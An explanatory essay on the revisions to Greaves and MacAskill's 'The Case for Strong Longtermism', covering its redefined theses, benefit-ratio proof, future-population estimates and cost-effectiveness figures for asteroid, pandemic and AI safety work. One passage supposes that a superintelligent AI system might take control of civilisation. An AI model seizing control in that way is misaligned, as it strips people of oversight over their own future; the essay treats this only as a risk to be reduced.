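# How Greaves and MacAskill revised "The Case for Strong Longtermism"

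## The argument and the versions of the paper

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important thing about people's present actions is their effect on the far future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend it in "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a paper that has appeared in three versions since 2019. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists the paper among the canonical defences of longtermism, the milder view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. MacAskill also wrote *What We Owe the Future*, a book defending longtermism. Greaves is a professor at Oxford and was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre there, from 2017 to 2022. The institute issued the first two versions of the paper as working papers.

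The idea is older than the paper. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, implies that people should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Nick Beckstead reached a similar conclusion in 2013 from somewhat broader assumptions. He argued that what matters most, in expectation, is to do what is best for the general course of humanity's descendants over millions, billions and trillions of years. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), group Bostrom, Beckstead, and Greaves and MacAskill together because all of them appeal to the astronomical scale of the future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say that *The Case for Strong Longtermism* adds a more rigorous argument, a much broader set of moral and empirical views on which it holds, and a new argument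 about duty.

### Basic concepts

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that one project will certainly save 50 lives, while another has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The second has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives, so it is the better choice on this measure, even though it will probably fail. Greaves and MacAskill calculate with expected value, but in both working papers they word the thesis so that it does not assume this way of handling uncertainty.

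Their claims are also ex ante, meaning that they concern how good an option is given the information available at the time of the decision, whatever happens later. For example, NASA began a survey of near-Earth asteroids in 1996. If no large asteroid turns out to be heading for Earth, the survey will have saved nobody from an impact. It may still have been well worth its cost ex ante, because nobody knew beforehand that no large asteroid was coming.

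The paper contains two theses, an axiological one about how good options are and a deontic one about what people ought to do. A person can accept the first and reject the second, just as she can accept that giving away half her income would have the best results but deny that she has a duty to do it. Greaves and MacAskill argue for the axiological thesis first, then add a premise about high stakes to argue for the deontic one.

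In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions as their benchmark for near-future good. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the nets save one life for about $4,000 on average, so each $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper bound on the near-future good that $100 can do, though they concede that they cannot prove it. A more speculative project might do more good in the near term, and so might work to reduce the suffering of farmed animals, which they set aside to avoid comparing species. They also leave out any effects the nets have on later centuries. A far-future project meets their standard if $100 spent on it does many times as much good, in expectation, as saving 0.025 lives.

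### The four steps

In *Summary*, the institute's short account of the 2021 paper, Thornley reduces the axiological argument to two premises: the expected number of future lives is vast, and people can predictably improve the far future. The argument moves from these premises to its conclusion by counting benefits equally whenever they occur and comparing their sizes.

The argument starts with the number of people still to come. A typical mammalian species lasts around 500,000 years, which would leave *Homo sapiens*, now around 300,000 years old, about 200,000 more. But humans could last longer because they live in a great diversity of environments and have some ability to detect and deflect asteroids, and Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. In the first version of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2019) therefore assumed at least 10^15 future people in expectation.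 A 1% chance of surviving for that billion years is enough to reach this figure, since 10 billion people per century over 10 million centuries makes 10^17 people.

Large possibilities dominate the expected number of future people because it is an average, not a median. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it. But if the baseline is 10 billion people per century for one million years, adding a 1% chance of one trillion per century for 100 million years raises the expected number by a factor of about 100. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill gave much more weight to two such possibilities, the settlement of space and digital sentience, meaning conscious artificial intelligence. They used scenarios from a separate study by Toby Newberry, which range from 10^14 future lives for an Earthbound civilisation that lasts as long as a typical mammal species to 10^45 for a digital civilisation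 across the Milky Way.

From these they concluded that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. They recognised the worry that a case built on this figure alone would rest on tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios, so they also ran their calculations with a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted estimate of 10^14. The restricted estimate gives no weight to space settlement or digital sentience, and is a tenth of what they had assumed in 2019. Some of the paper's examples beat the bednet benchmark on one estimate but fall short of it on another.

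A large future would carry little weight if later benefits counted for less. Greaves and MacAskill hold that they do not: a given benefit is equally good whether it comes next year or in ten thousand years. Greaves (2019), in *The Case for Longtermism*, a talk from June of that year, had already paired this claim with the potential size of the future. What it excludes is pure time preference, the practice of giving well-being less weight simply because it comes later. A modest rate is enough to block the argument. Suppose a constant population, equally well off forever, and a discount of 1% a year. The first hundred years then contain about 63% of all discounted well-being, and the whole infinite future after them contains about 37%. (In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill put the later part at about one third of the first century's amount. The correct ratio is nearer 60%, though the first century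 still outweighs everything after it.)

In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that a zero rate is close to essential for their case. As far as they can tell, nearly all moral philosophers accept it, although in 2021 they add that some theories of partiality would let people favour their own contemporaries. Economists are more divided. Both working papers cite a survey of academic experts on discounting in which 38% agreed with a rate at or near zero.

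The step that needs the most empirical support concerns our influence on the far future. The effects of an action become harder to predict as time passes, and the expected difference between two actions may shrink so quickly that their near-future effects matter more than their far-future ones. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. They accept that it is true of some decisions, and in 2019 they named tractability as the most important gap between their opening argument and a proof.

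Their answer relies on persistent states, which they called "attractor states" in 2019. A persistent state is one that will probably last for an extremely long time once the world is in it. Suppose the world might soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other. An action that makes the better state more likely then has an expected effect that lasts as long as the states do. Human extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is also persistent, though less obviously. Even on the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth a million lives in expectation.

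The other main example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. Such a system might take control, or an authoritarian ruler might use it to entrench an ideology, and either regime could last as long as civilisation does. People who hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, may see no harm in the mere absence of future lives. The example still has force for them, because many people might live under such a regime.

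Both examples depend on people being able to shift the probabilities at a reasonable cost, which is much harder to establish than the existence of persistent states. Greaves and MacAskill's fallback is that if no current project is good enough, a society could pay for research to find a better one or invest money in a fund for later use. They argue that the washing-out objection succeeds only if every available option has a negligible expected effect on the far future and it is nearly certain that no better option will ever arise or be discovered. But the fallback assumes, as they note, that later governments and philanthropists would act on the research and that a fund would keep to its purpose.

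It remains to compare the two periods. The 2019 version does so with a simple formula. Let *t* be the length of the near future and *T* the length of the whole future, and let ΔS and ΔL be the average differences in expected value that a choice between two actions makes per unit of time in the near and the far future. The total difference between the actions is then

*t* × ΔS + (*T* − *t*) × ΔL.

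If the near future is 100 years long and there is a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years, the far future has an expected length of about 10 million years, or 100,000 times the near future. A far-future project therefore does more good if its average effect per year is more than one hundred-thousandth of what the best near-future project achieves per year in the first century. Greaves and MacAskill call this a very low bar. But ΔL is an average over an immense period and could fall below that bar if effects wash out quickly enough, so the formula cannot replace the argument about persistent states. In the 2021 version, they instead compare the largest benefits available in each period, and they add an appendix that derives the axiological thesis from that comparison. Both versions reach much the same conclusion, that in the decisions they discuss, the best options are best mainly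 because of their effects on the far future.

### Publication history and the institute's list of changes

The Global Priorities Institute released the first version in September 2019 as Working Paper 7-2019, with the label "Work in Progress" under the authors' names. The rewritten version followed in June 2021 as Working Paper 5-2021. Greaves and MacAskill also wrote a shorter account for general readers with Elliott Thornley. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* starts from the same two claims, about the number of future people and the equal importance of all consequences. The 2021 paper's one-sentence statement of the thesis also appears in a text by Greaves and MacAskill dated 2023, which Greaves and Tarsney quote word for word in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

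Oxford University Press published the paper in 2025 as chapter 2 of *Essays on Longtermism*, a 608-page open-access volume that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The hardback came out on 2 September, but at least one other chapter, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden's *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, had appeared on 18 August.

The most direct statement of what changed between the two working papers comes from the institute itself. On 9 August 2021 the Global Priorities Institute (2021), in *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*, told readers of an online forum that the paper had undergone "significant revisions", and it listed four main changes:

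- a revised definition of both axiological and deontic strong longtermism
- more detail on the empirical questions about opportunities to reduce existential risk
- a new section on fanaticism, the worry that expected value may be a poor guide where tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs are at stake
- a new section on cluelessness, the worry that people have no adequate basis for judging the far-future effects of their actions

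The two texts match this description, but they also differ in ways that the institute did not list. Some of these differences are visible in the tables of contents.

| Topic | 2019 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of future people | At least 10^15 | At least 10^24, with 10^18 and 10^14 as more cautious figures |
| Speeding up progress | A separate subsection | No separate subsection |
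| Objections about uncertainty | One subsection on decision theory and one on risk aversion | A five-part section on cluelessness and a section on fanaticism |
| Non-aggregationism, the view that small benefits to many people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one | Among the objections to the axiological thesis | In the section on duty |
| Formal proof | No appendix | An appendix that derives the axiological thesis |

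The institute gave no reasons for any of the four changes. It mentioned that forum users had already discussed the 2019 version but did not credit them with any of the revisions. In the same post, it announced a working paper by Beckstead and Thomas on tiny probabilities and enormous values, which Greaves and MacAskill cite in their new section on fanaticism. It also announced one by Thorstad, who argues that longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than its proponents suppose. The timing makes some influence plausible, but neither the post nor the 2021 paper gives these works as the reason for a revision. Greaves and MacAskill do acknowledge outside pressure on one point. In the section on duty, they compare far-future projects with voting and with fighting in a war, where the expected benefit to any one other person is also tiny. They then admit that none of their examples involves giving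 up the chance to save many identified people, and in a footnote they thank an anonymous referee for pressing the point.

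## How the main claim was redefined

The wording of the axiological thesis changed in nearly every part between the two working papers. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill made a claim about "a wide class of decision situations". In each of these, they held, the option that is best ex ante belongs to a fairly small subset of options, those with the best effects on the very long-run future. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill made a claim about "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and they split it into two clauses:

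- (i) every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future
- (ii) every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future

They rewrote the deontic thesis in the same form.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | A wide class | The most important ones facing agents today |
| Options covered | The single best option | Every near-best option |
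| Rank for the far future | Within a fairly small subset of the best | A large share of the greatest available benefit |
| Far-future benefit compared with near-future benefit | No requirement | Much larger |
| Start of the far future | 100 or even 1000 years from now | 100 years from now |

Whether an option is "near-best" is measured on a scale from zero, the status quo, to the greatest benefit available. For a spending decision, the status quo means that the money does nobody any good. If the best option would save 1,000 lives and near-best means at least 90% of the maximum, then any option that saves at least 900 lives is near-best. Greaves and MacAskill don't specify the percentage or the multiple that counts as "much" more.

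Greaves had voiced doubts about the 2019 wording before the rewrite. In an interview published by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, she called the definition "surprisingly messy" and asked how small the subset had to be and how wide the class. She and MacAskill had rejected several earlier attempts, and had considered saying that the best option is almost always the very best one for the long run. But a small adjustment to a project might make it very slightly worse for the long run and massively better for the short run. Longtermists do not mean to rule out such trades, so the "small subset" allowed them. The forum user MichaelA (2021), however, in *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"*, found the 2019 paper's account of the claim more precise, thorough and clear than anything else on the subject.

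The new wording deals with the first of Greaves's questions, because a percentage of the greatest benefit, unlike the size of a subset, does not depend on how finely one divides the options. A gift of $100 and a gift of $101, for example, could count as one option or two. "Most important" is harder to define, and Greaves and MacAskill offer no measure of it. They say that their chosen decisions matter greatly for both present and future beings, but in their conclusion they base the importance of these decisions on the chance to influence the far future. A reader who doubts that people have this influence could therefore also doubt that these are the most important decisions.

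### From the benefit ratio to the thesis

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill argue for the two clauses indirectly, through a premise they call the benefit ratio. Under this premise, the greatest far-future benefits that people can obtain without net near-future harm are many times the greatest near-future benefits. The premise holds if even one option offers such a far-future benefit. In an appendix, they derive the clauses from the premise by assuming that an option's overall benefit is the sum of its near-future and far-future benefits.

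Suppose the ratio is 10, so that the greatest near-future benefit is 10 units and the greatest far-future benefit without net near-future harm is 100 units. The option that offers those 100 units is worth at least 100 overall, because it does no net harm in the near future. The best option is therefore also worth at least 100, and any option that reaches 90% of the best is worth at least 90. Since no option gets more than 10 units from the near future, a near-best option gets at least 80 from the far future. That is 80% of the greatest far-future benefit without net near-future harm, as clause (i) requires, and 8 times the greatest near-future benefit, as clause (ii) requires.

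More generally, let *n* be the benefit ratio and let ε be the largest shortfall from the maximum that still counts as near-best (0.1 in the example). A near-best option then delivers at least

- 1 − ε − 1/*n* of the best harmless far-future benefit, and
- (1 − ε)*n* − 1 times the greatest near-future benefit.

With a ratio of 1,000, these figures are 89.9% and 899 times. With a ratio of 2, the second figure is only 0.8 times, so clause (ii) holds only if the ratio is well above 1.

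The 2019 paper contains an early form of this argument. Greaves and MacAskill reasoned that if the greatest long-term improvement is at least ten times the greatest short-term one, the best option overall must have at least nine tenths of the greatest long-term value. This is the formula above with ε set to zero. The 2021 proof extends the result from the best option to every near-best one.

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill also assumed that no available option does significant net harm in the short term. In 2021 they made this an explicit restriction, and they prove clause (i) only for options that meet it. Without the restriction, clause (i) can fail. Suppose one project offers the greatest near-future benefit, 6 units, and a second, harmless project offers 60 units in the far future, so the ratio is again 10. A third project offers 100 units in the far future but does 50 units of harm in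 the near future, for a total of 50. The second project is the best of the three, yet it has only 60% of the greatest far-future benefit. Greaves and MacAskill call the restriction innocuous in the context of their argument. That seems fair for examples such as asteroid detection, which need not harm anyone now, but the restriction makes the theorem slightly weaker than the definition.

### What the second clause adds

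Clause (ii) excludes cases that the 2019 definition allowed. Suppose a vaccination programme does as much good as saving 100 lives in this century and 20 lives afterwards, and every alternative does less in both periods. The programme is the best option both overall and for the far future, so this decision fits the 2019 definition, but it violates clause (ii) because most of the programme's benefit comes in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill accepted such cases in 2019, writing that if the option with the best short-run effects is also among the best for the long run, their thesis follows "almost trivially".

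For a single decision, the 2021 conditions are harder to meet in two respects, because they apply to every near-best option and require the far-future benefit to be larger than the near-future one. They are easier to meet in another respect, because the options that are best for the far future no longer have to be few. Suppose that every project open to a donor does 100 units of good in the far future and between 0 and 10 units in the near future. Both 2021 clauses hold, although the far future gives the donor no reason to prefer one project to another. The 2019 definition excludes this case because all the projects, rather than a few, are best for the far future. In the 2020 interview, Greaves used a similar case to explain why she and MacAskill had not defined longtermism by where most of an action's value lies.

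The two versions also differ in how many decisions they cover. If the two clauses hold only when people decide how to spend unrestricted money or which career to pursue, the 2021 thesis may be true while the 2019 thesis is arguably false. The 2021 thesis makes a stronger claim about each decision but covers fewer decisions, so neither version implies the other.

### The advice to ignore the near future

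In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill followed their definition with advice on using it. They wrote that when evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore all the effects" in the first 100 or even 1000 years. They added that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". Vaden Masrani criticized this passage in 2020, and other writers replied to him.

The words "in the first instance" and "often" limit the passage to describing a way of drawing up a shortlist. It does not give permission to disregard people alive today, though it is easy to read that way. Under this advice, events of the next century can still matter. An asteroid impact in 50 years would count because of its effects on all the centuries after it.

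The remark about tie-breakers is harder to defend because it does not fit the 2019 definition. Suppose one project offers only 100 units of far-future benefit, while another offers 95 in the far future and 8 in the near future. The second is better overall, by 103 to 100, because of its near-future effects, even though the far-future benefits are not tied. The definition included the "small subset" to allow such trades.

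The 2021 version no longer uses the word "ignore" in this sense and omits the remark about tie-breakers. Greaves and MacAskill add that they do not regard the available near-future benefits as small in any absolute sense. But they keep the method, writing that where clause (i) holds, one can find the near-best options by looking "in the first instance only" at far-future effects. The main change here is in tone, though they also removed a sentence that overstated the thesis.

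### How many decisions the thesis covers

The change in scope is larger. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill built their case around Shivani, a philanthropist who will spend $10,000 on whatever would most improve the world. They then argued that the thesis probably extends to a fairly wide variety of other decisions, and listed this extension as one of the paper's four advances on earlier work.

In one of Greaves and MacAskill's examples, Sophie must choose between two deworming programmes in different countries. The first treats more children per dollar. The second operates in a country with faster economic growth, so each treated child's later income gains compound more. Considering the longer term could therefore reverse the programmes' ranking, even though Sophie considers only deworming. Greaves and MacAskill admitted that the example involves decades rather than millennia, which places it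 in the near future by their own definition. They gave no worked case on the longer timescale.

Sophie does not appear in the 2021 version. Greaves and MacAskill write there that it is "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects also matter more in a much wider class of decisions. Their examples are whether to have a child and government policy choices within a relatively narrow cause area. They say that strong longtermism follows from their chosen cases even if the two clauses hold for no other decision.

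The new definition arguably changed little of substance. Shivani is still in the paper, and so is Adam, a graduate who must choose between development economics and AI safety research. The main example is now a society deciding how to spend its money, but Greaves and MacAskill had already noted in 2019 that Shivani could just as well be in charge of government funds. On this view, the new phrase identifies more clearly the decisions that the old argument supported. Greaves and MacAskill also seem not to have abandoned the broader definition altogether. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, also from 2021, Greaves and colleagues still define strong longtermism as a claim about "many situations". Even so, Greaves and MacAskill did claim less in 2021, when they described as only possible an extension that they had called likely in 2019.

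### Thorstad's limits on the scope

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad calls the 2021 thesis "scope-restricted". He uses the 2019 definition to avoid ruling out a wider scope from the start, and notes that Greaves and MacAskill remain sympathetic to one. In a talk on the same subject, he said he chose the 2019 definition because the phrase "wide class" makes the issue clearer. He targets the claim that the best option is near-best for the long term and has expected long-term benefits larger than the short-term effects of any available option, arguing that three factors make this false of many decisions.

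One possibility, which Thorstad calls rapid diminution, is that large long-term effects are so improbable that they add little to an option's expected value. For example, if an option's long-term effects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of an effect above 50 lives is less than one in a million. Thorstad supports this with research on how long historical effects last. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. He accepts that some effects may have lasted much longer, such as the African slave trade's damage to social trust, but he regards such findings as rare and often disputed.

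Another factor is that good and bad possibilities cancel out. Thorstad calls this "washing out", but the paper's washing-out hypothesis is about effects that fade with time. People usually have little evidence about the long-term value of their actions, so they should give similar weight to benefits and harms of the same size, which then largely cancel in the expected value. Forecasts offer little help, because studies of predictions over 20 to 30 years have mixed results, and Thorstad knows of none that test forecasts over centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields.

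Thorstad also points out that people can choose only among options they are aware of. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might greatly improve the course of history, but a donor with $5,000 has no way of finding those children and in practice chooses among about half a dozen charities. Greaves and MacAskill's answer is to fund research into better options. Thorstad replies that research works best when people lack only a little knowledge.

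These factors affect the 2019 claim much more than the 2021 one. The evidence from bombed cities concerns losses of people and income that a society can recover from, so it counts directly against the hope that Sophie's choice will matter for millennia. It has little bearing on extinction, which is irreversible. Thorstad suggests that the thesis may have held when the US Congress decided in the 1990s to fund the asteroid survey, because the effects would last, the science was good and the project was already known. He is more doubtful about engineered pandemics and AI, where evidence is thinner and efforts can backfire. His example is that effective altruists invested $30 million or more in OpenAI in the hope of making the industry safer, but may instead have helped a company build dangerous systems. This objection does apply to the 2021 version, since Greaves and MacAskill rely on both risks.

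### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves later made a similar distinction with Tarsney. They argue that the standard case for longtermism establishes only a minimal form of it. On the minimal view, philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology (risks of extinction or of something irreversible and about as bad). On the expansive view, there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, and far-future effects are the main consideration in nearly all decisions. Greaves and Tarsney think the expansive view may be true, but they find the arguments for it much less robust and more speculative.

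Greaves and Tarsney use examples to show what would have to be true for the claim's scope to widen. A transport minister cannot give the transport budget to AI safety research, and a person choosing breakfast cannot choose a disarmament treaty instead. But a nutritious breakfast might make her slightly more productive, which might slightly raise economic growth, which might make some difference to the far future. Whether such faint effects outweigh the taste of the breakfast depends on the stakes. They probably do not if work on existential risk is 10 or 100 times as good as the best near-term projects, but they might if it is better by 10 or more orders of magnitude. Greaves and Tarsney call this argument suggestive but inconclusive.

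The two views also differ on how much money could go to the far future before the thesis stopped being true. Greaves and MacAskill had raised this question in a footnote to the 2021 version, where they call neglectedness crucial to their argument. They are not sure whether strong longtermism would still be true, or would still call for large changes, if 10% of world output already went to the most valuable long-term projects. They claim only that the world today is far below the best level of spending on such projects. In 2019 they had likewise expected the thesis to hold at the current margin, since most other people and institutions favour near-term results and leave good long-term projects unfunded.

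Greaves and Tarsney show that the best level of spending on existential risk depends greatly on the benefit ratio. They assume that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending brings the same additional benefit, and that the world now spends 0.001% of its output on existential risk, about $1 billion a year. If another dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to people in extreme poverty, the best level is about 0.25% of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%.

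The same assumptions give a rough answer to the question in the footnote. Raising spending from 0.001% to 10% of world output is a 10,000-fold increase, so it would cut the value of the next dollar by a factor of 10,000. The ratio would have to be 100,000 today to still be 10 at that point. With bednets as the benchmark, Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply a present ratio of 4,000 on their restricted estimate of future lives and 40 million on their low estimate. If returns are logarithmic over so wide a range, the thesis would fail at 10% of world output on the restricted estimate but survive on the low one. Greaves and Tarsney describe the case for the logarithmic model as far from conclusive.

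## The cost-effectiveness figures and the case for AI safety

These ratios depend on how much good particular projects can do in the far future. Most of Greaves and MacAskill's examples are projects that could steer the world towards a better persistent state.

In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill slightly loosened the definition of such a state. The 2019 version required that the world "tend" to remain in an attractor state and be "fairly likely" to settle into one, while the 2021 version requires only that the expected stay be extremely long and that the world "might" settle there. The new wording fits human survival better. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of dying out within 1,000 years and a 10% chance of lasting 100 million years. It would be odd to say that humanity tends to survive, but its expected future is about 10 million years long, so its survival counts as a persistent state under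 the 2021 definition.

### Examples kept and dropped

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill discussed five ways to improve the far future: faster progress, asteroid defence, action on climate change, better world government and safer AI. Faster progress does not depend on persistent states. If a technology arrives in 2029 instead of 2030, and everything afterwards also happens a year early, people at every later date are slightly better off. The gain is the difference in value between a year at the end of history and a year today. If well-being levels off within a few thousand years, this gain is modest. But if 10^17 people eventually live lives ten times as good as today's, a year of that civilisation is worth over 100,000 times as much as the whole lives of everyone now alive. They added in a footnote that faster progress might also bring humanity's end a year closer, in which case the world would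 lose the value of the year 2029.

They dropped this example in 2021, along with climate change. In 2019 they had suggested that a warmer climate could permanently slow growth, reduce the population the planet can support or destroy ecosystems. But they were unsure whether it qualified as an attractor state, since the main harm might be a costly but temporary period of adaptation. In the 2021 introduction, they instead cite climate change and nuclear waste as two exceptions to society's neglect of the distant future. That may be why they no longer use climate change as an example, but they give no reason.

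In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill made a separate calculation for world government. They supposed a 1% chance that one forms in the next century, and that $1 billion of grants would raise average well-being under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that this improvement lasts until civilisation ends. With 10^15 people to come, $10,000 of grants would be equivalent to saving 100 lives. Bednets then cost $3,500 per life saved, so $10,000 spent on them would save about three. MichaelA put the grants' advantage at about 30 times and warned that this left a fairly small margin for error.

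By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill had reduced the example to a footnote that mentions the risk of a totalitarian world government. They kept part of the concern in their discussion of dictators who use AI to stay in power. They also moved pandemics from a footnote into the main text, so the three worked examples were now asteroids, pandemics and AI.

### The population figures

The change from 10^15 future people to a main estimate of 10^24 multiplies every result by a billion. The 2019 version already included 10^24, but as the population of a single scenario, in which humans settle 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems for a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill used it to show that 10^15 was conservative. In 2021 they treated 10^24 as the lowest expectation a reasonable person could have. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself add 10^32 expected lives.

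The low estimate of 10^18 requires only a one in a billion chance that humans settle the solar system, and the restricted estimate of 10^14 requires only a 0.1% chance that they last a billion years on Earth.

A reader could use an even lower estimate of the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate, based on the age of the species, that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years in expectation if it faced only natural risks. At 10 billion people per century, that makes about 9 × 10^12 future people, less than a tenth of the restricted estimate. Greaves and MacAskill think this figure is too low, but they acknowledge that technology creates new extinction risks and that the population may shrink after 2100.

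### Lives saved per $100

For asteroids, the 2019 version used an estimate by the researcher Jason Matheny that $20 billion of improved defences would save 8 billion life-years, at $2.50 each. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill made their own calculation. They assumed that an asteroid at least 10 km wide would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction if it hit Earth, and that advance warning would let people cut this risk by a twentieth. On these assumptions, NASA's asteroid survey, which cost $71 million up to 2012, reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10^-16 per $100.

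Further searching is less valuable because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids. The remaining chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the rest could cost $1.2 billion.

The pandemic figure relies on a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century. Greaves and MacAskill excluded the highest estimate and averaged the other two to get 1 in 22,000. They then assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce this risk by 1% in relative terms.

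| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, to 2012 | 500 million lives | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

All the projects beat bednets on the main and low estimates. On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only project still open to donors that beats them. Pandemic preparedness falls slightly short, and would beat bednets if the risk were 1 in 16,000. Further asteroid detection falls short by a factor of almost 1,000.

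The AI figure comes from a short calculation:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century is 0.1%.
- Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent 1% of these catastrophes.
- The $1 billion therefore reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.
- There are 10 million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by 10^-12.

Multiplying 10^-12 by 10^14 future lives gives 100 lives.

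In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill simply supposed that $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI by 0.001%. With 10^15 future people, spending $100 would then do as much good as saving 1,000 lives. The 2021 version explains where the reduction might come from but leaves its size unchanged, so the two AI results differ only because the versions assume different numbers of future people.

### How good the AI inputs are

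Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They cite two surveys on the size of the risk, one of 352 AI researchers and one of participants at a conference on global catastrophes. The median answer in both was 5%, so their figure of 0.1% is cautious by comparison. They cite no source for their own estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes.

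More recent surveys give no reason to lower the risk figure. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question on the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Some individual researchers give estimates above that median. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic also gave a figure above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

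Critics doubt that such numbers mean much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it asked four different questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This answers the complaint about wording fairly well, but not the point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that experts have no track record of predicting advanced AI, which makes it hard to tell how well calibrated they are.

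Other surveys do not remove this difficulty. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the survey question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree more closely than human experts do, but they were trained on much the same human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But catastrophic harm there meant harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are much smaller than extinction.

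If the risk is 5% and the other inputs stay the same, $100 is worth 5,000 lives on the restricted estimate instead of 100. The result also doesn't depend much on the unsupported 1%. Even with a risk of 0.1%, $1 billion would match bednets on the restricted estimate if it prevented one in 400,000 catastrophes.

Past spending matters too, because the best opportunities usually get funded first. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill called AI safety extremely neglected. They cited the Open Philanthropy Project as the only major foundation with a key focus on it, spending under $30 million a year. That figure is from 2020 and covers one funder, so it is a poor guide to what another dollar would achieve in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, a hundredfold rise in funding since then would reduce the restricted figure from 100 lives to 1, which is still 40 times the benchmark.

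More seriously, the work might backfire. Suppose there is a 60% chance that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes and a 40% chance that it causes as many as it would have prevented. The expected benefit then falls by four fifths, to 20 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate. If harm is more likely than success, the figure becomes negative, and a larger future population makes it more negative.

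Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think success is no more likely than harm. This is plausible for research on making AI systems do what people intend, but less convincing for grants to a company that also builds those systems. Thorstad's example of OpenAI is awkward for them because in 2019 they had suggested it as a place where Shivani could fund safety work. In 2021 they mentioned OpenAI only as one of several organisations that do such research.

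### Counting only people alive today

Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that AI safety matches bednets when 25 billion lives are at stake (0.025 lives divided by 10^-12), though they do not calculate this number themselves. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as bednets save. With a risk of 0.1%, the case for AI safety therefore depends on counting future people, but only as many as would live in about two centuries.

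If the risk is 1%, the same $100 saves 0.08 present lives, more than it would if spent on bednets. At the surveys' median of 5%, it saves 0.4. These figures are somewhat too high, because the risk is spread over a century and many people alive today will die of other causes first. They also exceed the bednet benchmark by a smaller margin than the figures that include future people. A hundredfold rise in funding could reduce 0.4 to 0.004, well below that benchmark.

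If AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets even when counting only present lives, strong longtermism may still be true, because far more lives are at stake in the far future. But strong longtermism would then change less about what people should fund, because someone who cared only about the next hundred years would also choose AI safety.

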